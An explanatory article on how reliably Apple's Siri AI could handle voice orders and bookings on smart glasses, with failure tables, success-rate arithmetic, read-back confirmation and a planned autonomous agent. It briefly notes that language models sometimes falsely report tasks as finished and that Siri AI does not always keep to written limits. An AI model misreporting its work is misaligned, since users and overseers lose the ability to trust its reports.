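The usual side-by-side test is also very short. In *I asked Apple's new Siri AI and Google Gemini*, Grabham (2026) put ten questions to each assistant, and followed it in July with *I asked Apple's new Siri AI and ChatGPT the same 10 questions*. Ten questions can give readers an impression of the assistants, but they are too few to measure reliability. An assistant that succeeds 95 percent of the time would answer all ten without a mistake about 60 percent of the time, and one that succeeds 90 percent of the time would do so about 35 percent of the time. A perfect score therefore does little to distinguish them.

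By the usual statistical standard, a tester would need 59 successes in a row to conclude that the success rate is above 95 percent, and about 300 in a row to conclude that it is above 99 percent. The requests would also have to resemble what people actually ask and be spoken amid street noise. A magazine is unlikely to place 300 coffee orders for a test, but Apple or a large coffee chain could do so with a dummy account.

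### How a request can go wrong

A failed coffee order might be Apple's fault, the coffee chain's, or nobody's in particular. The table lists the main kinds of failure when a wearer asks Siri AI to order a coffee or book a restaurant table.

| Failure | Example | Who can prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Misheard speech | Siri hears "eleven" instead of "seven" | Mostly Apple |
| Wrong app | A task lands in Reminders instead of TickTick | Mostly Apple, helped by the developer's descriptions |
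| Wrong detail | Siri picks the wrong branch of a restaurant | Both |
| Failure inside the app | The saved card has expired | The developer |
| False report of success | Siri says "Booked", but the restaurant never accepted | Both |
| Delay or lost connection | The phone loses its signal in an elevator | Each company for its own servers, neither for the mobile network |

Misheard speech is less of a problem than it was for the old Siri. Mayo thinks Apple's dictation is still a bit behind, but the language model can usually work out the request from the other words even when the transcription is wrong. Context helps less with times, quantities and names. "A table at seven" and "a table at eleven" are both sensible requests, so the model can't detect the mistake from the sentence alone. The app can catch only plainly absurd values, such as a dinner for 70.

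Apple and the developer share responsibility for getting details right. Siri AI extracts the restaurant's name from the sentence, but the app may do the searching, and only the app's data shows that there are two branches. If the app returns just the nearest one, Siri AI receives nothing that would prompt it to ask which one the wearer meant. A developer who tests with a phone may never notice the problem, because the screen shows the address.

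A false report of success is probably the worst failure on glasses, because the wearer has no reason to check. For example, a booking app might report success as soon as it has sent a request, before the restaurant has accepted it. Siri would then announce a booking that doesn't exist. The developer can prevent this by making the app wait for the restaurant's answer, though this means a longer silence for the wearer. Apple also has to make sure that Siri reports the app's result accurately, since language models sometimes report tasks as finished when they aren't.

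A lost connection can duplicate an order as well as delay it. If the signal drops after the app sends an order but before the reply arrives, the order may already have gone through, and the customer could pay for two lattes when Siri tries again. The standard solution is to give each order a unique number so that the server can recognize a repeat and ignore it. Online payment systems already do this, so a large chain probably would too, but a small developer who had relied on customers to look at the screen might not.

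### The arithmetic of several steps

Suppose a coffee order has five steps. Siri has to hear the request correctly, choose the right app and fill in the right details. The app then has to place the order, and Siri has to report the result accurately. If each step works 95 percent of the time and the steps fail independently, all five will work about 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵). At 99 percent per step, all five will work about 95 percent of the time.

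These figures are an illustration, since nobody has published success rates for the individual steps. The last column assumes 20 requests a week.

| Success rate of each step | Success rate of the whole request | Failed requests per week |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | About 8 |
| 95% | 77% | 4 or 5 |
| 99% | 95% | 1 |
| 99.8% | 99% | 1 every five weeks |

An assistant that got each step right 99 percent of the time instead of 95 would fail about once a week instead of most days, even though a wearer would hardly notice the difference in any single step.

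In practice the steps would not be independent. A noisy street might cause Siri to mishear both the restaurant and the time in the same request. When errors cluster in the same requests like this, more requests succeed overall. With five steps at 95 percent each, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 75 percent, if no two steps ever fail in the same request, to 95 percent, if all five always fail together. Multiplying the five rates gives a result near the low end of that range.

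An average success rate also doesn't show how consistently an assistant completes the same task. In 2024, Yao, Shinn, Razavi and colleagues measured this in *τ-bench*, a test of AI agents that handle customer service for a simulated shop and airline. A language model played the customer, and the agent used software tools to look up and change orders. The researchers then checked whether the database ended up in the correct state. GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's leading models at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks. It succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than 25 percent of the shop tasks.

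Newer models do far better than GPT-4o on such tasks, so these numbers can't be used to estimate Siri AI's reliability. But the measure suits the glasses because people order the same coffee and take the same ride many times. Even if each order had a 95 percent chance of success, the chance of eight successful orders in a row would be only about 66 percent.

### Confirming and correcting

Apple can improve these odds without improving the model by having Siri read the order back before the app places it. The wearer can then catch a misheard word, a wrong app or a wrong detail. If Siri gets each of those first three steps right 95 percent of the time, it gets all three right about 86 percent of the time. If the wearer also notices nine mistakes out of ten and repeats the request once, with the same chance of success, that rises to about 97 percent.

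The right order would then reach the app about 97 percent of the time. A wrong order would reach it less than 2 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent if Siri had not asked. In the remaining cases, the wearer would hear a second mistake and presumably take out the phone instead. The read-back does not make the last two steps more reliable, so the whole request would succeed about 87 percent of the time, up from 77 percent. If the app could also detect its own failures and safely try once more, that would rise to about 92 percent.

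Confirmation helps more than the rise from 77 to 87 percent suggests, because it prevents most of the serious mistakes. Giving up and using the phone is a nuisance, but it is less serious than taking a taxi to the wrong address.

Reading the order back takes time. If the request takes ten seconds and the read-back and answer take another six, the average order would take about 18 seconds, including occasional corrections. Stratechery's *The iPhone's Last Stand* argues that on wearable devices, anything longer than a few seconds is much less convenient than swiping on a phone. By that standard, even the original ten seconds is too long. The standard is too strict for someone carrying shopping or pushing a stroller, but it seems about right for someone already holding their phone.

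To catch a mistake, a read-back also has to include the detail that is wrong. A wearer who hears "Shall I order it?" can't tell that Siri has chosen a branch across town. "A large latte from the Market Street Starbucks for $6" takes longer but exposes more mistakes. People who hear the same sentence every morning may stop listening, and would then catch far fewer than nine mistakes in ten. A sensible app would therefore ask only when an order is expensive, unusual or hard to reverse, which Apple's conditional confirmations allow.

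### The beta label, testing tools and the time left

Apple is releasing Siri AI slowly and with a beta label, an approach that Tom Mainelli of IDC suggested in Fast Company Middle East may prove right. People are now using Siri AI on phones, where they can see most mistakes and fix them with a tap, so Apple can find faults before anyone depends on it without a screen. But a beta label doesn't make the assistant more reliable, and it would look odd on the main feature of a new product, particularly after the delay that followed Apple's 2024 promises.

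Apple has given developers the Siri Integration Advisor, which provides feedback in Xcode on how an app connects to Siri, according to AI Strides. It has also given them Siri Evaluations. A coffee chain, for example, could script 200 ways to ask for a latte and run them after every change to its app to check whether Siri still picks the right tool. Such evaluations are close to the systematic test that outsiders lack, but companies have little reason to publish poor results.

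Scripted requests cover only what the developer thinks of, and nobody can list everything people might say now that they no longer need set phrases. An app's developers also know what it calls things, so they may not think to test the words a customer would use. For now, they can't get much outside help either. According to AI Strides, a company's internal testers can try the preview, but external testers on TestFlight, Apple's service for distributing unfinished apps, cannot.

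If App Store submissions open in spring 2027 and the glasses ship near the end of that year, customers will have perhaps half a year or more to use custom actions on their phones first. That should be long enough to find common faults in popular apps, and Apple could improve the models on its servers in the meantime without changing the glasses. But it would leave little time to fix other problems, and Gurman has already warned that late software could delay the launch.

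### Ternus and a more independent Siri

John Ternus, who became Apple's chief executive on September 1, 2026, reportedly wants Siri to do more on its own. In a newsletter on November 8, a week before the report on the glasses, Gurman wrote that Ternus had pressed the software chief, Craig Federighi, in a private meeting to speed up Apple's plans. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Bericht*, adds that Ternus wanted Apple to move quickly beyond obligatory improvements to Siri. Federighi, who has also been in charge of AI since late 2025, is reportedly more skeptical of the technology and worries about privacy and security.

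According to Gurman's sources, Apple eventually wants Siri to work as an autonomous agent that completes ongoing tasks without a separate command for each one. *Apple Could Turn Siri AI Into an Autonomous Agent in 2027* (Levytam, 2026) describes a Siri that could keep pursuing a task between conversations. For example, someone might ask it to watch for a free table at a popular restaurant and book one when it appears. Quintet presents 2027 as Gurman's estimate of when the shift could begin, and Apple is not known to have set that year as a deadline.

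Ternus has been more careful in public. On a November 2 call with financial analysts, he described Siri as "primarily request-based today" and called agents promising, but stressed that users must be fully aware of the access they grant, Herrera reports. AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026) takes this to mean that Apple will wait until it is sure people understand the risks. The public and private positions are compatible, since a chief executive can want engineers to work faster and still delay a release until it is safe.

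Competition explains some of Apple's urgency. The investor Gene Munster calls personalized agents the biggest risk to Apple's ecosystem and estimates that about 20 million people already use them (Prior, 2026, *Apple (NASDAQ: AAPL) CEO Ternus Privately Drives Siri Agent Push*).

An agent could suit the glasses well. Stratechery points out that it removes most of the interaction that makes wearables tiresome, because a few seconds of speech could start hours of work. But an agent would have to be more reliable than an assistant that handles one request at a time, because small error rates add up quickly over many steps. In the preview, Siri AI can make up to 32 tool calls within a single app skill. If each call worked 99 percent of the time and nothing corrected the failures, all 32 would succeed only about 72 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent each, they would all succeed about 97 percent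 of the time. A good agent would notice some of its mistakes and try again, so it would succeed more often than these figures suggest.

The wearer would also be less able to catch mistakes. Someone ordering a coffee can hear the order read back and reject it. An agent that finds a free restaurant table while the wearer is at work has to either interrupt them, possibly in a meeting, or book without asking. As a compromise, the wearer could set limits in advance, such as "any evening this week, for two people, with no deposit", and the agent would ask only about anything outside them. Apple would have to enforce those limits in ordinary code, because Siri AI does not always follow written instructions.

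The glasses as Gurman describes them need Siri to book a ride or a table on request, which Apple has already opened to developers. They do not need Siri to act autonomously. The push for an autonomous agent could help if it brings better models and more engineers, or it could draw people away from making simple requests dependable. Mike Rockwell, who led the rebuilding of Siri, is reportedly considering leaving the job or the company in 2027, so Apple may also have to manage a change of leadership in the year it hopes to ship the glasses. Prior names Amar Subramanya, a Google veteran who joined Apple in 2025, and Sebastien Marineau, one of Federighi's deputies, as the people who would take on most of the work.
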